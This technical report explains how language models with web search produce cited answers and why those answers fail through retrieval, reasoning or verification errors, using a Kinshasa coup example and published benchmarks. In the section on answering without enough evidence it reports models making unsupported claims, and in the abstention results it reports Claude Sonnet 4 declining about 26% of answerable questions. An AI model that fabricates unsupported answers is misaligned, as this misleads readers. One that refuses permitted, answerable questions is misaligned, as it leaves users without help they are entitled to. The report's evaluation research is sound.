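# Retrieval, reasoning and verification failures in language model answers that cite sources

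## How a language model produces an answer with sources

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and they can search the web and cite sources so that readers can check their answers. An answer with sources deserves trust only if the search finds the needed evidence, the model draws the right conclusion from it, and a person or program checks the result. Failures at these three steps are called retrieval, reasoning and verification failures, respectively.

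Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches passages and the model answers using both those passages and its training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia.

### One question, from query to check

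*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example with several documents from a web search and a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. Document 2 gives Kinshasa as the capital, and document 4 reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Document 2 doesn't mention the date, which appears word for word in document 4, but a reader who doesn't know which city is the capital needs both documents, so a complete answer cites both. The question has two hops, where a hop is one step of search or inference in a question that requires linking several facts.

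The system first has to decide whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, lists the requests that lead Claude to search, such as news, current prices, and facts about people or organisations that might have changed. Claude answers directly when a request draws on established facts, mathematics or coding concepts. A coup in 2004 is settled history, so Claude could easily answer the Kinshasa question without searching, and it would then have no document to cite. Google describes a similar decision for Gemini and adds that a single prompt can produce several search queries. For the Kinshasa question, two queries, one for the capital and one for coups in that city, would probably work better than the user's own wording.

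The search then ranks passages against the query. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages, about 21 million of them. One neural network converted each passage *z* into a vector (a list of numbers) *d(z)*, and a second converted the question *x* into a vector *q(x)*. The ranking came from multiplying the two:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

The left side is the probability that the search component assigns to passage *z* for question *x*, and it rises with the product of the vectors. BM25, an older method that is still in use, doesn't use neural networks. It counts the words that the query and passage share and gives rarer words more weight. Both methods score one passage at a time, and neither measures whether a set of passages together is enough to answer the question. Document 2 should score well on a query that contains "capital" and "DR Congo".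 If document 4 mentions only Kinshasa, it shares little with the query except the word "coup".

The system then keeps the highest-ranking passages (Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training) and drops the rest. With Anthropic's basic search tool, every search result goes into the model's context, which is the text the model can read when it writes an answer. In newer versions of the tool, Claude first writes and runs code to filter the results. Filtering saves space, but document 2 could also be dropped at this step, because a passage about Congolese geography seems to have little to do with coups.

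In Buchmann and Gurevych's tests, for example, the context contains instructions, three worked examples, the passages, and the question, in that order. Each passage is preceded by its number in square brackets. Each question comes with about 20 passages, of which one to four are evidence and the rest are distractors. For multi-hop questions, the instructions tell the model to use only the supplied passages, answer in a single phrase, and give the number of every passage that a reader would need to verify the answer.

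The model now generates the answer. In the 2020 system the generator worked from one passage at a time, and one version of it combined the results for a candidate answer *y* like this, summing over the top-ranked passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Higher-ranked passages had more weight, but the generator never received documents 2 and 4 together. A prompt like Buchmann and Gurevych's puts all the passages in one context, so the model can link the capital to the coup. If it does, it writes "28 March 2004". The wrong answer in their example is "1960", which no combination of the documents supports.

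The model then writes the citation markers, which are also tokens. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave a model a short document and the opening of an answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is", and measured how strongly the model favoured an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The model predicts the bracket and the number inside it the same way it predicts any other token, so it can write the correct date and then cite documents 3 and 4, leaving out the one that identifies the capital. Buchmann and Gurevych call this a citation failure, as opposed to a response failure, where the answer itself has no support.

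Commercial interfaces usually deliver citations as structured data rather than bare numbers. Google's annotations give the start and end positions of a stretch of text and the web address cited for it. Anthropic's include the page's title, its address and up to 150 characters of the cited content. A reader can often check a date from an excerpt that short, but often needs more text to check an argument.

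The last step is to check whether the cited material supports the answer. A reader, a second program inside the system, or a researcher months later can do this. Completing the earlier steps does not guarantee that this check happens. Google's published workflow goes from the user's prompt through searching and processing to the finished response, and it lists no separate stage for comparing the response with its source pages.

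### Answering without reading

A model can also produce the date with no documents at all. Lewis and colleagues use the term parametric memory for the generator's parameters, as opposed to the searchable index outside the model. In this report, the term means what a model can state from training, without any source in its context. When Lewis and colleagues gave the generator the opening "The Sun" and no retrieved documents, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, which was already stored in its parameters.

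People can inspect an index, correct it, or replace it with a newer one, whereas a model's parameters are hard to revise and it is hard to trace a statement back to its source in training. But a model can still draw on parametric memory when it has retrieved documents. With document 2 in its context, it may still get "Kinshasa" from training, and the sentence would look the same as if the answer had come from the document.

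Buchmann and Gurevych's definition requires a model to cite the relevant document even when it could have stated the fact from training, because the citation is for the reader's benefit. Van Dort and Heuss instead ask whether the model used the document to construct its answer. A citation to a relevant document that the model didn't use would meet the first standard but not the second.

### From one search to many rounds

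The process described so far retrieves documents only once. If document 4 isn't in the results, the model has to answer without it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, calls this static retrieval, in which the system fetches the chunks of text most similar to the query and writes its answer from those. A system can instead use the results of one search to decide what to search for next.

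Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce such a system to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the content of one page. At every step the model chooses the next action from the question and everything returned so far. Such an agent could look up the capital, find "Kinshasa", search for coups in Kinshasa, open the page that reports one, and stop. It could also stop after the first search, with only half the evidence.

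Yu and colleagues distinguish deep search, which looks for a specific fact, from deep research, which turns material from many sources into a long report. In their terms, the Kinshasa question is a deep search task, while a history of Congolese coups would call for a deep research agent, which searches in many rounds and cites sources in its report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit as products of this type, and describes a common loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

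Many of these systems split the work among several agents, each a model running with its own instructions and its own context. In Anthropic's design, a lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the context loses text once it passes 200,000 tokens. It then starts sub-agents that search in parallel and send back condensed findings, and decides whether to request more searches. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which an orchestrator assigns tasks, reader agents inspect the documents, aggregator agents compile mini-reports, and a writer agent combines these into the final text. Because the work is divided this way, the agent that writes a cited sentence may never have had the source page in its context.

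*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. Suppose a searcher condenses document 4 to "coup in Kinshasa, March 2004", and a researcher agent rewrites that as "a 2004 coup in the Congolese capital", citing only document 4. The note now lacks the day of the month and any trace of document 2, and the orchestrator can't recover either from it. The orchestrator can search again, leave the gap, or fill it from parametric memory.

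### Three ways of attaching a citation

Plain retrieval-augmented generation produces an answer without citations. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that citations require an additional mechanism. The three main mechanisms differ in when they link a claim to its source.

The simplest method is to have the model write the citations together with the answer in a single pass, as in the Kinshasa walk-through. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, describe each citation made this way as a local choice that depends on the text so far and the evidence the search returned. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) places Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode in this group and notes that the model can overlook a relevant source while it is writing.

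A system can instead choose the evidence before writing. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) does this in three steps. The model first copies the relevant spans from the sources. It then sorts the spans into ordered groups, one group per planned sentence. Finally, it writes the sentences one by one, each from its own group of spans and the sentences before it. For the Kinshasa question, a good plan would put the span about the capital and the span about the coup into the same group, and the resulting sentence would automatically carry both citations. The risk moves to the first step. If that step misses the span about the capital, the finished sentence has no citation for it. Although the instructions steer the writing toward the chosen spans, the model can still draw on its parametric memory.

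The third way is to write first and look for citations afterwards. A second pass finds sources for the draft's claims, either among the documents already collected or through a new search. In Anthropic's research system, for example, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report after the lead agent has finished, and identifies where the citations belong. This pass can use the whole draft, which is an advantage over choosing citations mid-sentence, but it looks for sources to support claims that are already written. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* warns that an error can survive if this pass wrongly accepts an unsupported claim.

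The terminology is unsettled. In that last work, "pre-hoc" means choosing passages before writing, while Schreieder and colleagues use it for any system that retrieves before it writes, including most systems that write citations and answer together. Buchmann and Gurevych add that methods that use a language model to choose evidence beforehand or to find citations afterwards are slower because they need several model calls.

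### Entailment and model judges

Most researchers test whether a source supports a claim by checking for entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true when the passage is true. The passage is called the premise and the claim is called the hypothesis. Buchmann and Gurevych use a plain-language version, in which evidence supports a statement if one can truthfully say "according to the evidence, [statement]".

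Documents 2 and 4 together entail the claim "A coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo on 28 March 2004", but neither strictly entails it alone. Document 2 doesn't mention a coup, and document 4 requires the reader to know that Kinshasa is the capital. A test that checks each cited document separately would reject both citations, while a lenient grader who already knows the capital would accept document 4 alone. If the model had written "a successful coup", the two documents would no longer be enough unless document 4 reports that the coup succeeded.

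Because the definition takes the documents as true, the entailment holds even if document 4 has the date wrong. Conversely, "1960" might be the correct date of some other coup, but it would still fail because nothing in the documents supports it. Some tests therefore use three labels. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that Lewis and colleagues used, labels each claim by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to decide. "There was a coup in Kinshasa in 1960" would get the third label, since a coup in 2004 doesn't rule out an earlier one.

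People can apply the test by hand, but a long report may contain hundreds of claims. Slobodkin and colleagues used a smaller model, trained to recognise entailment, and counted the sentences it classed as supported. More recent work often uses a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Hirsch and colleagues use GPT-5 mini. The judge first extracts every span of the input that supports a given sentence, and the procedure checks that those spans occur in the input. In a further prompt, the judge decides whether the spans together entail the sentence. If either check fails, the judge tries again, and the case is set aside if every retry fails.

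A judge can also grade more than entailment. Anthropic's judge gives an answer a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, based on whether the claims match the sources, whether the cited sources match the claims, whether the answer is complete, whether the sources are good, and whether the agent used its tools sensibly. Because one grade covers all of these, an answer could score well despite a few bad citations.

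A judge is a language model and can make the same kinds of mistake as the model under test, so its verdicts need to be compared with human ones. Hirsch and colleagues had two people independently label each of 50 sentences, with a third to settle disagreements, and compared those labels with the automated verdicts. Buchmann and Gurevych avoid judges in their main benchmark by using questions whose correct answers and documents are known in advance. Scoring the Kinshasa example would only require checking for 2 and 4 among the cited numbers. A free-form research report has no such answer key, so measures such as citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support) usually depend on a judge.

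## What counts as a retrieval, a reasoning or a verification failure

A retrieval failure occurs when the evidence needed for the answer doesn't reach the model's context. A reasoning failure occurs when the needed evidence is in the context but the model draws a wrong conclusion. A verification failure occurs when a check could have caught an error but the system never ran it, or ran it and missed the error.

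The wording of a wrong answer rarely shows whether retrieval, reasoning or verification failed. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about software, records the mechanism of each failure separately from its visible symptom. An agent that never finds the right file and an agent that misreads it can both give a confident wrong answer.

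### The substitution test

To identify the failure, take a wrong answer, replace one stage's output with the correct output, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer becomes right. A run with such a replacement is an oracle condition. (Fault injection goes the other way and puts a known error into a working run, as one of the methods in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) does.)

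At least three different runs could produce "1960", the wrong answer in the Kinshasa example from Buchmann and Gurevych.

In the first run, the search returns document 2, which names the capital, but misses document 4, which reports the coup. The model writes "1960" from parametric memory instead. With document 4 in the context, the model writes "28 March 2004", so this was a retrieval failure.

In the second run, the context contains both documents and another that gives 1960 as the year of independence. The model mistakes that year for the date of the coup. This is a reasoning failure because the evidence is already in the context. A better search would not fix the answer, but connecting the capital in document 2 to the coup in document 4 does.

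The third run starts like the second, but a model judge compares the draft with the documents before release and passes "1960". The correct output here is a rejection, which would stop the wrong date but supply the right one only if the system tried again and succeeded. The test for a verification failure is therefore whether the wrong answer would still have reached the reader if the judge had rejected the draft. Here it wouldn't have, so the run contains both a reasoning failure and a verification failure. A verification failure always follows some other error, since otherwise there is nothing to catch.

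If the judge rejects "1960" and the system releases it anyway, the case is what *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls "detection without consequence", which it lists separately from "no re-check". Replacing the verdict does nothing, because it was already correct. It still makes sense to count the case as a verification failure, as long as a check includes acting on its result.

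### What each repair is worth

The test works well on a single answer that only one replacement can fix. It gets messier when applied to a whole benchmark. Suppose that for 70 of 100 questions the model has a sufficient context, meaning one with enough information for a definite answer. It gets 80% of those right, and 30% of the rest, mostly from memory or luck. Its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65

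With perfect retrieval, every question would have sufficient context, and accuracy would rise to 80%, assuming the model does as well on the questions that gain sufficient context as on those that already had it. With perfect reasoning and the old search, the model would correctly answer all 70 questions that had sufficient context and keep its nine lucky answers, for an accuracy of 79%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Gain in points |
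| --- | --- | --- |
| As built | 65% | – |
| Perfect retrieval only | 80% | 15 |
| Perfect reasoning only | 79% | 14 |
| Both | 100% | 35 |

The separate gains add up to 29 points, but the joint gain is 35. The other 6 points come from questions that lack evidence and that the model would get wrong even with it (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). Fixing only one stage leaves these questions wrong, assuming none of them is among the nine lucky answers. In general, this remainder is the product of the two stages' failure rates, so it is small when both stages rarely fail and grows quickly as both fail more often.

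The order of repair therefore changes which failure looks larger. A team that fixes retrieval first gains 15 points from it and then 20 from reasoning, and will probably conclude that reasoning was the bigger problem. A team that starts with reasoning gains 14 points and then 21 from retrieval, and will conclude the opposite. Evenly splitting the 6 points that depend on the order gives 18 for retrieval and 17 for reasoning, but the even split is a convention rather than a measurement.

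The 79% also depends on how a model with perfect reasoning would respond when the context is insufficient. If it declined to answer, it would lose the nine lucky answers, getting 70 questions right and leaving 30 unanswered. Its accuracy would rise by only 5 points, even though it would no longer give any of the 35 wrong answers.

The same calculation can be done with real counts. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to search and reason, then tested it on 500 questions from each of two multi-hop datasets. A language model given the correct answers judged whether the retrieved documents and reasoning steps contained enough information to reach those answers.

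| | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient, answered right | 245 | 93 |
| Sufficient, answered wrong | 114 | 127 |
| Insufficient, answered right | 16 | 0 |
| Insufficient, answered wrong | 125 | 280 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, perfect retrieval alone would add about 16 points and perfect reasoning alone about 23. Another 9 points of the shortfall can't be attributed to either one alone. On MuSiQue, which was much harder for this model, the figures are 24, 25 and 32, so the unattributed share is the largest. That share would presumably be smaller for a stronger model. The estimate also assumes that questions with missing evidence are no harder to reason about than the others, which may well be false.

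In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system and ran it on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. The system made 832 errors. An automated classifier assigned 560 of them to the stages that select evidence and 272 to the stage that writes the answer. The researchers then changed how they split the documents and passed more text to the model. Errors from the evidence stages fell to 246, while errors from the writing stage rose slightly to 288, increasing from a third of all errors to more than half.

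Nobody had changed the writing stage. The rise is consistent with how failures are counted, since some questions that had lacked evidence would now fail for the second reason. But the extra text may also have confused the model, and the classifier agreed with human labels on the responsible stage in only 57.8% of cases.

### Cases that strain the definitions

**Bad reasoning can cause a bad search.** Suppose the model mistakes Brazzaville, the capital of the neighbouring Republic of the Congo, for the capital of the DR Congo. It searches for coups in Brazzaville, and the search doesn't return document 4. Either giving the model documents 2 and 4 or correcting the mistake before the search would fix the answer.

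The classification depends on what "correct output" means. If it means the evidence that the user's question needs, retrieval failed. If it means the best results for the query that the search engine received, the search engine worked correctly and the reasoning failed. The definition at the start of this section uses the first meaning, because it is about whether the evidence arrived, so the false belief is the cause of a retrieval failure. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning and gives such cases their own label. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) goes further and counts all essential information missing from a model's input as a reasoning failure, so "reasoning failure" means nearly opposite things in different papers.

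**A right answer from memory can still be a retrieval failure.** Suppose the context holds only document 2, and the model writes "28 March 2004" because it learned the date in training. The answer is right, so the substitution test has nothing to repair. But the needed evidence never reached the context, which makes this a retrieval failure by definition. Such cases were uncommon in He and colleagues' counts, with 16 among 261 right answers on 2WikiMultihopQA and none among 93 on MuSiQue. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that errors inside a run are closely related to a wrong final answer but not equivalent to one.

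Removing evidence can expose these cases, because an answer that is right both with and without the retrieved passages didn't need the search. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, had a model answer 1,540 questions about long conversations under both conditions. With the best combination of storage and search, the passages improved the answer 79% of the time and left it unchanged 6.6% of the time.

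**A false source.** The search returns Document 4, which gives the wrong date for the coup, and the model repeats the error. The model's reasoning is sound. If the collection also holds an accurate account that the search missed, this is a retrieval failure, because replacing the search results would fix the answer. If it doesn't, the needed evidence is still absent from the context, but the cause is a gap in the collection that no search of it could have fixed.

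Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the collection from their classification, which is reasonable if the aim is to debug the software. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering*, an undated essay, objects that an assistant for benefits claimants is still wrong if it retrieves perfectly from an outdated manual. Counting such faults is surely the better standard for the claimant. The limits of "the collection" are also unclear for an agent that searches the open web.

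In a citation failure, the model gives the right answer but cites the wrong source. For example, it gives the right date but cites document 3 instead of document 2. Replacing the search results or the inference can't improve the answer, because it is already right. A citation failure counts as a verification failure only if a check of the citations was skipped or missed the error.

### Where published classifications disagree

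Jiao and colleagues built a system that repairs failed runs of question-answering agents, so each of their labels has to point to a repair. Their diagnosis model sees the correct answer and works through the run in a fixed order:

1. If the agent's answer is right but worded differently from the accepted one ("27 years old" for "27"), it is a Format Error.
2. Otherwise, if the retrieved passages are sufficient for the correct answer, it is a Reasoning Error, located at the first step that goes wrong.
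3. If the passages are insufficient, the model traces the names in each query. A query is valid if its names come from the question or from earlier passages, and it is specific and aimed at relevant information. A valid query that fails to bring back the evidence makes a Retriever Error.
4. A query that rests on an invented name, an unsupported assumption or a wrong direction is "poisoned". If that is why the evidence is missing, it is a Search Error.

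A Format Error isn't a retrieval, reasoning or verification failure, because the answer is right and the grader rejects it only for not being an exact match.

The rules aren't quite consistent about runs that contain both wrong and valid queries. Suppose the agent first searches for a coup in Brazzaville, then corrects itself and searches for a coup in Kinshasa, and the search engine still misses document 4. This is a Search Error under the rule in the main text, where the earliest error decides, but a Retriever Error under the rule in the appendix, where a single valid query with failed results is enough.

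The boundary between Retriever Error and Search Error is hard to apply, and Jiao and colleagues call it "inherently ambiguous". A larger model labelled 3,131 failed runs, putting 52% under Retriever Error and 22% under Search Error. The diagnosis model, trained to reproduce such labels, matched them on 89.1% of the Retriever Errors but only 62.0% of the Search Errors. Both sets of labels came from models, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the labels are right.

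The distinction between Retriever and Search Errors may not matter much for repair. When the researchers reran the 587 misdiagnosed cases with the larger model's labels, the repair success rate rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%. Most of the mix-ups were between these two error types, and the repairs for both involve new searches. Dropping the error types altogether had a larger effect, cutting the accuracy gain on MuSiQue from 11.4 points to 6.3. However, Zhang, Peng and Weng (2026), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Taxonomy-based Error Categorization*, improved agents' answers on several benchmarks without such categories, so a taxonomy can help but is not required.

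Leung and colleagues sort errors by component. They list 16 types in four stages:

- **Chunking** splits documents into passages. In one example, a passage explains why "the country" has so many typhoons without naming the Philippines, so the search ranks it too low.
- **Retrieval** finds candidate passages. It may miss the relevant ones, or match the keywords but not the intent of the question.
- **Reranking** reorders the candidates and drops some. In one example, the system found a defendant's eight-year sentence and then ranked the passage too low to pass it on.
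- **Generation** writes the answer. Its eight types include fabricated content, misinterpretation, numerical error and failure to abstain.

An error in any of the first three stages is usually a retrieval failure as defined here, because the evidence doesn't reach the context. An exception is a question about which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium, where the accepted answer is "Unable to answer". The reranker passed on irrelevant passages that mentioned New York, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange". Leung and colleagues attribute the error to the reranker, but under this report's definitions it is a reasoning failure, because no missing passage would have supplied an answer and the model should have declined.

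The human annotators assigned each error to the earliest stage that went wrong. The automated classifier works backwards, first testing whether the generation stage had enough evidence. Of 377 errors, the annotators assigned 161 to retrieval and 93 to generation, while the classifier assigned 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. So even within one taxonomy, the labels depend on the method used to assign them.

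He et al. sort errors into retrieval, reasoning and answer failures. In an answer failure, the reasoning is sound but the final answer doesn't match it. These failures made up 5.7% of the errors they reviewed. Under the definitions above, they are reasoning failures, because the evidence was available but the stated conclusion was wrong.

Their retrieval category is broad and includes some failures that look like poor reasoning. When asked for the birthplace of the founder of Leister Technologies, their model searched for the founder, got a result about Louis Leitz, who founded a different company, and answered with a place linked to him. Retrieval failed because the needed evidence was missing, but a careful reader would have noticed that the name was wrong and searched again.

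Applying each set of rules to variants of the Kinshasa question gives these labels:

| What went wrong | Definitions used here | Jiao and colleagues | Leung and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model has the wrong capital and searches for coups there | Retrieval failure, caused by reasoning | Search Error | Closest: missed retrieval | Retrieval failure |
| The model finds the capital and stops searching | Retrieval failure, caused by reasoning | Search Error by default, with no poisoned query to point to | Closest: missed retrieval | Retrieval failure |
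| The system finds document 4 but drops it before the model reads it | Retrieval failure | Retriever Error | Reranking error | Retrieval failure |
| The model reasons correctly to 2004, then writes "1960" | Reasoning failure | Reasoning Error | Generation error | Answer failure |
| Document 4 has the wrong date | Retrieval failure, possibly caused by the collection | Retriever Error | Excluded | Retrieval failure |

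The first two rows don't fit Leung and colleagues' system well because it searches once, using the user's question, so a model's false belief can't affect the query.

Labels can also overlap within one scheme. Yuan and colleagues define a retrieval failure as not retrieving enough information, and a utilisation failure as a wrong answer despite at least one relevant passage. If a question needs two documents, the system retrieves only one and the answer is wrong, both definitions fit. They found retrieval failures on 11% to 46% of questions and utilisation failures on only 4% to 8%, but for questions that need several passages, that split depends partly on which label the judge chooses when both fit.

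None of the three classifications in the table has a verification category. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, do include "verification mechanism failure", which covers agents that don't cross-check critical or conflicting information. It made up 8.72% of the failures they found, but they count it as a retrieval failure, so their retrieval total isn't comparable with anyone else's.

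### Is every released error a verification failure?

If every error that a check could in principle have caught counted as a verification failure, every wrong answer that reaches a reader would count, and the label would be useless for telling errors apart.

The best reply is to count only checks that the system could have run with the documents, tools and time it had. When documents 2 and 4 are in the context, the system can clearly compare "1960" with them. If document 4 is missing, the system can still check the remaining documents and find that no passage supports "1960", although it can't find the right date there. But if document 4 has the wrong date and the system can search only a closed collection with no other account of the coup, no available check would expose the error, so the wrong answer isn't a verification failure. With web search, the same system may be able to find a second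 source in one query.

This reply has a weakness, because "reach" can be interpreted very broadly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares ways of organising agents that estimate probabilities for prediction markets. In one design, the agents work in a strict sequence, and the later ones have no chance to check the evidence passed to them. The paper calls this design "a plausible breeding ground" for verification failures. But no agent in such a run skips a check it could have made. The designer left the check out, so the failure is in the design rather than the run.

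An agent can nearly always search once more, and in hindsight it is easy to name a check that would have caught a particular error. The label "verification failure" is therefore informative only if the evaluator decides beforehand which checks the system should make, such as comparing every date with the cited passage.

An error that starts in one stage and slips past a check in another can be counted in two ways. The first is to count it only where it began. Cemri et al. (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, give verification its own category but treat it as a final safeguard, so they attribute an error to its original stage even if a verifier later missed it. This avoids double counting but hides how often the checks fail. The second is to give an error more than one label, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does on the grounds that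 a failure can have several interacting causes. In the worked example, 21 of the 35 wrong answers lacked evidence and 14 had it. If comparing the answers with the retrieved passages would have exposed all 35, then all 35 also count as verification failures under the second method. A perfect check that could only withhold answers would then have released the 65 right answers and none of the wrong ones.

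## Retrieval failures: the needed evidence never reaches the model

In the Kinshasa example, the evidence in document 4, which reports the coup, can fail to reach the model in at least six ways. The model may not search, or may search for the wrong thing. The search engine may rank the document too low. The system may cut the document off before the sentence with the date, or hold an old copy that lacks it. Or the model may find the capital and stop searching. In each case the model lacks evidence it needs, so a test for retrieval failure has to start by checking whether the context holds enough to answer the question.

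### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a question Q and a context C as having sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to Q, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place.

In the paper's example, the question is where Bob was born. A context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient, because Bob may have been born somewhere else. Adding that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes it sufficient. The model may combine facts from the context but may not invent a link between them. Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding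 a sentence about Ali's train ride from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity.

Relevance is a weaker condition, and the sentence about Bob's mother meets it. A search engine that scores passages by similarity would probably rank that sentence highly. *OA-RAG* (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026) grades evidence as entailed, supported, related or unrelated. Evidence is "related" if it bears on the question but can't determine the answer. It is "supported" if the answer reasonably follows from it, perhaps with help from the model's own knowledge, but isn't strictly implied. The mother's birthplace is related evidence, or at most weak support.

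Entailment differs from sufficiency because testing it requires a candidate answer, such as "Bob was born in New York", to compare with the context. A context is sufficient if it settles the question, so a system can test for sufficiency before the model writes anything and without an answer key. The answer the context supports may be false, so the test misses cases where the search returned a false or outdated source and left out an accurate one.

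Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, marking whether each context was sufficient to answer its question, and compared several automatic methods with those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. An entailment model matched 83%, even though it was also given the correct answers, and it missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts. With only 115 pairs, the 93% could easily be off by several points.

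### Answering anyway

With these automatic labels, Joren and colleagues found that 55.4% of their questions from the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue had insufficient context. Across their datasets, the leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes/no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or had learned all but one fact, which the context supplied.

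The models also declined less often once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is expected, because retrieval makes more questions answerable. But all the models gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient and they should have declined.

Newer results suggest that this depends heavily on the instructions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. The rate dropped to zero after one sentence was added to the prompt, instructing the model to answer only from the material and to say where the material fell short. For the much older Llama 3.1 8B, the rate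 fell from 90% to 6%. This was a small pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person. A stronger judge put the Haiku figures at 85% and 2%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The 35–62% from 2024 probably also depends partly on the prompt.

A model can also decline too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined every question with contradictory evidence, but it also declined about 26% of the answerable questions. GPT-5 declined 6.5% of the answerable questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 4.6%.

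Context that almost answers the question seems to be the hardest case. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages with no information about the answer to pages that give only the broader category it belongs to, such as a type of disease instead of the specific disease. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time when the page had no information about the answer, but only 55.3% of the time when it gave the category. Across the three small models in the main comparison, only 45.5% to 59.4% of the answers based on category-only pages were right. These models declined more often with a page that lacked the information than with no page, by 28.5 percentage points on average. So extra text doesn't always make a model overconfident, although the 2024 figures might suggest it does.

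*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on a harder case, in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the correct one in a passage. It counts only abstention as correct. Instructions to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when it was altered in this way. The scoring seems demanding, because the altered passage counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model could reject the passage only by detecting a conflict with information it already had or something odd in the text.

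None of these experiments covers the strongest current models, so how often those answer without enough evidence is still unclear.

### BrowseComp-Plus and the value of a fixed corpus

To measure how much accuracy a system loses through retrieval, researchers need to know which documents it should have found. Nobody has a complete list of these for the open web, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a closed collection of documents.

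BrowseComp-Plus builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are deliberately hard to find. One requires finding a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, with three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*. OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking and supplementing the pages, and 830 questions remained. The final corpus has 100,195 documents, including an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question and many distractors found through Google searches for parts of the questions.

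Each model could search this corpus with BM25, the keyword method, or with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares vectors. In an oracle condition, the researchers instead put all the evidence documents into the model's context.

| Model | Keyword search | Neural search | Evidence handed over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% |

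GPT-4.1 scored 79 points higher in the oracle condition, where it was given the evidence documents, than when it used keyword search. It still missed 6.51% of questions, but reviewers confirmed that the documents answered them, so those errors were reasoning failures. The two models were 25 points apart with neural search but only 10 points apart when given the evidence, so the weaker model's main handicap was in searching. The oracle condition also spares the model from writing queries, choosing what to read and deciding when to stop, so the gains don't reflect the quality of the search engine alone.

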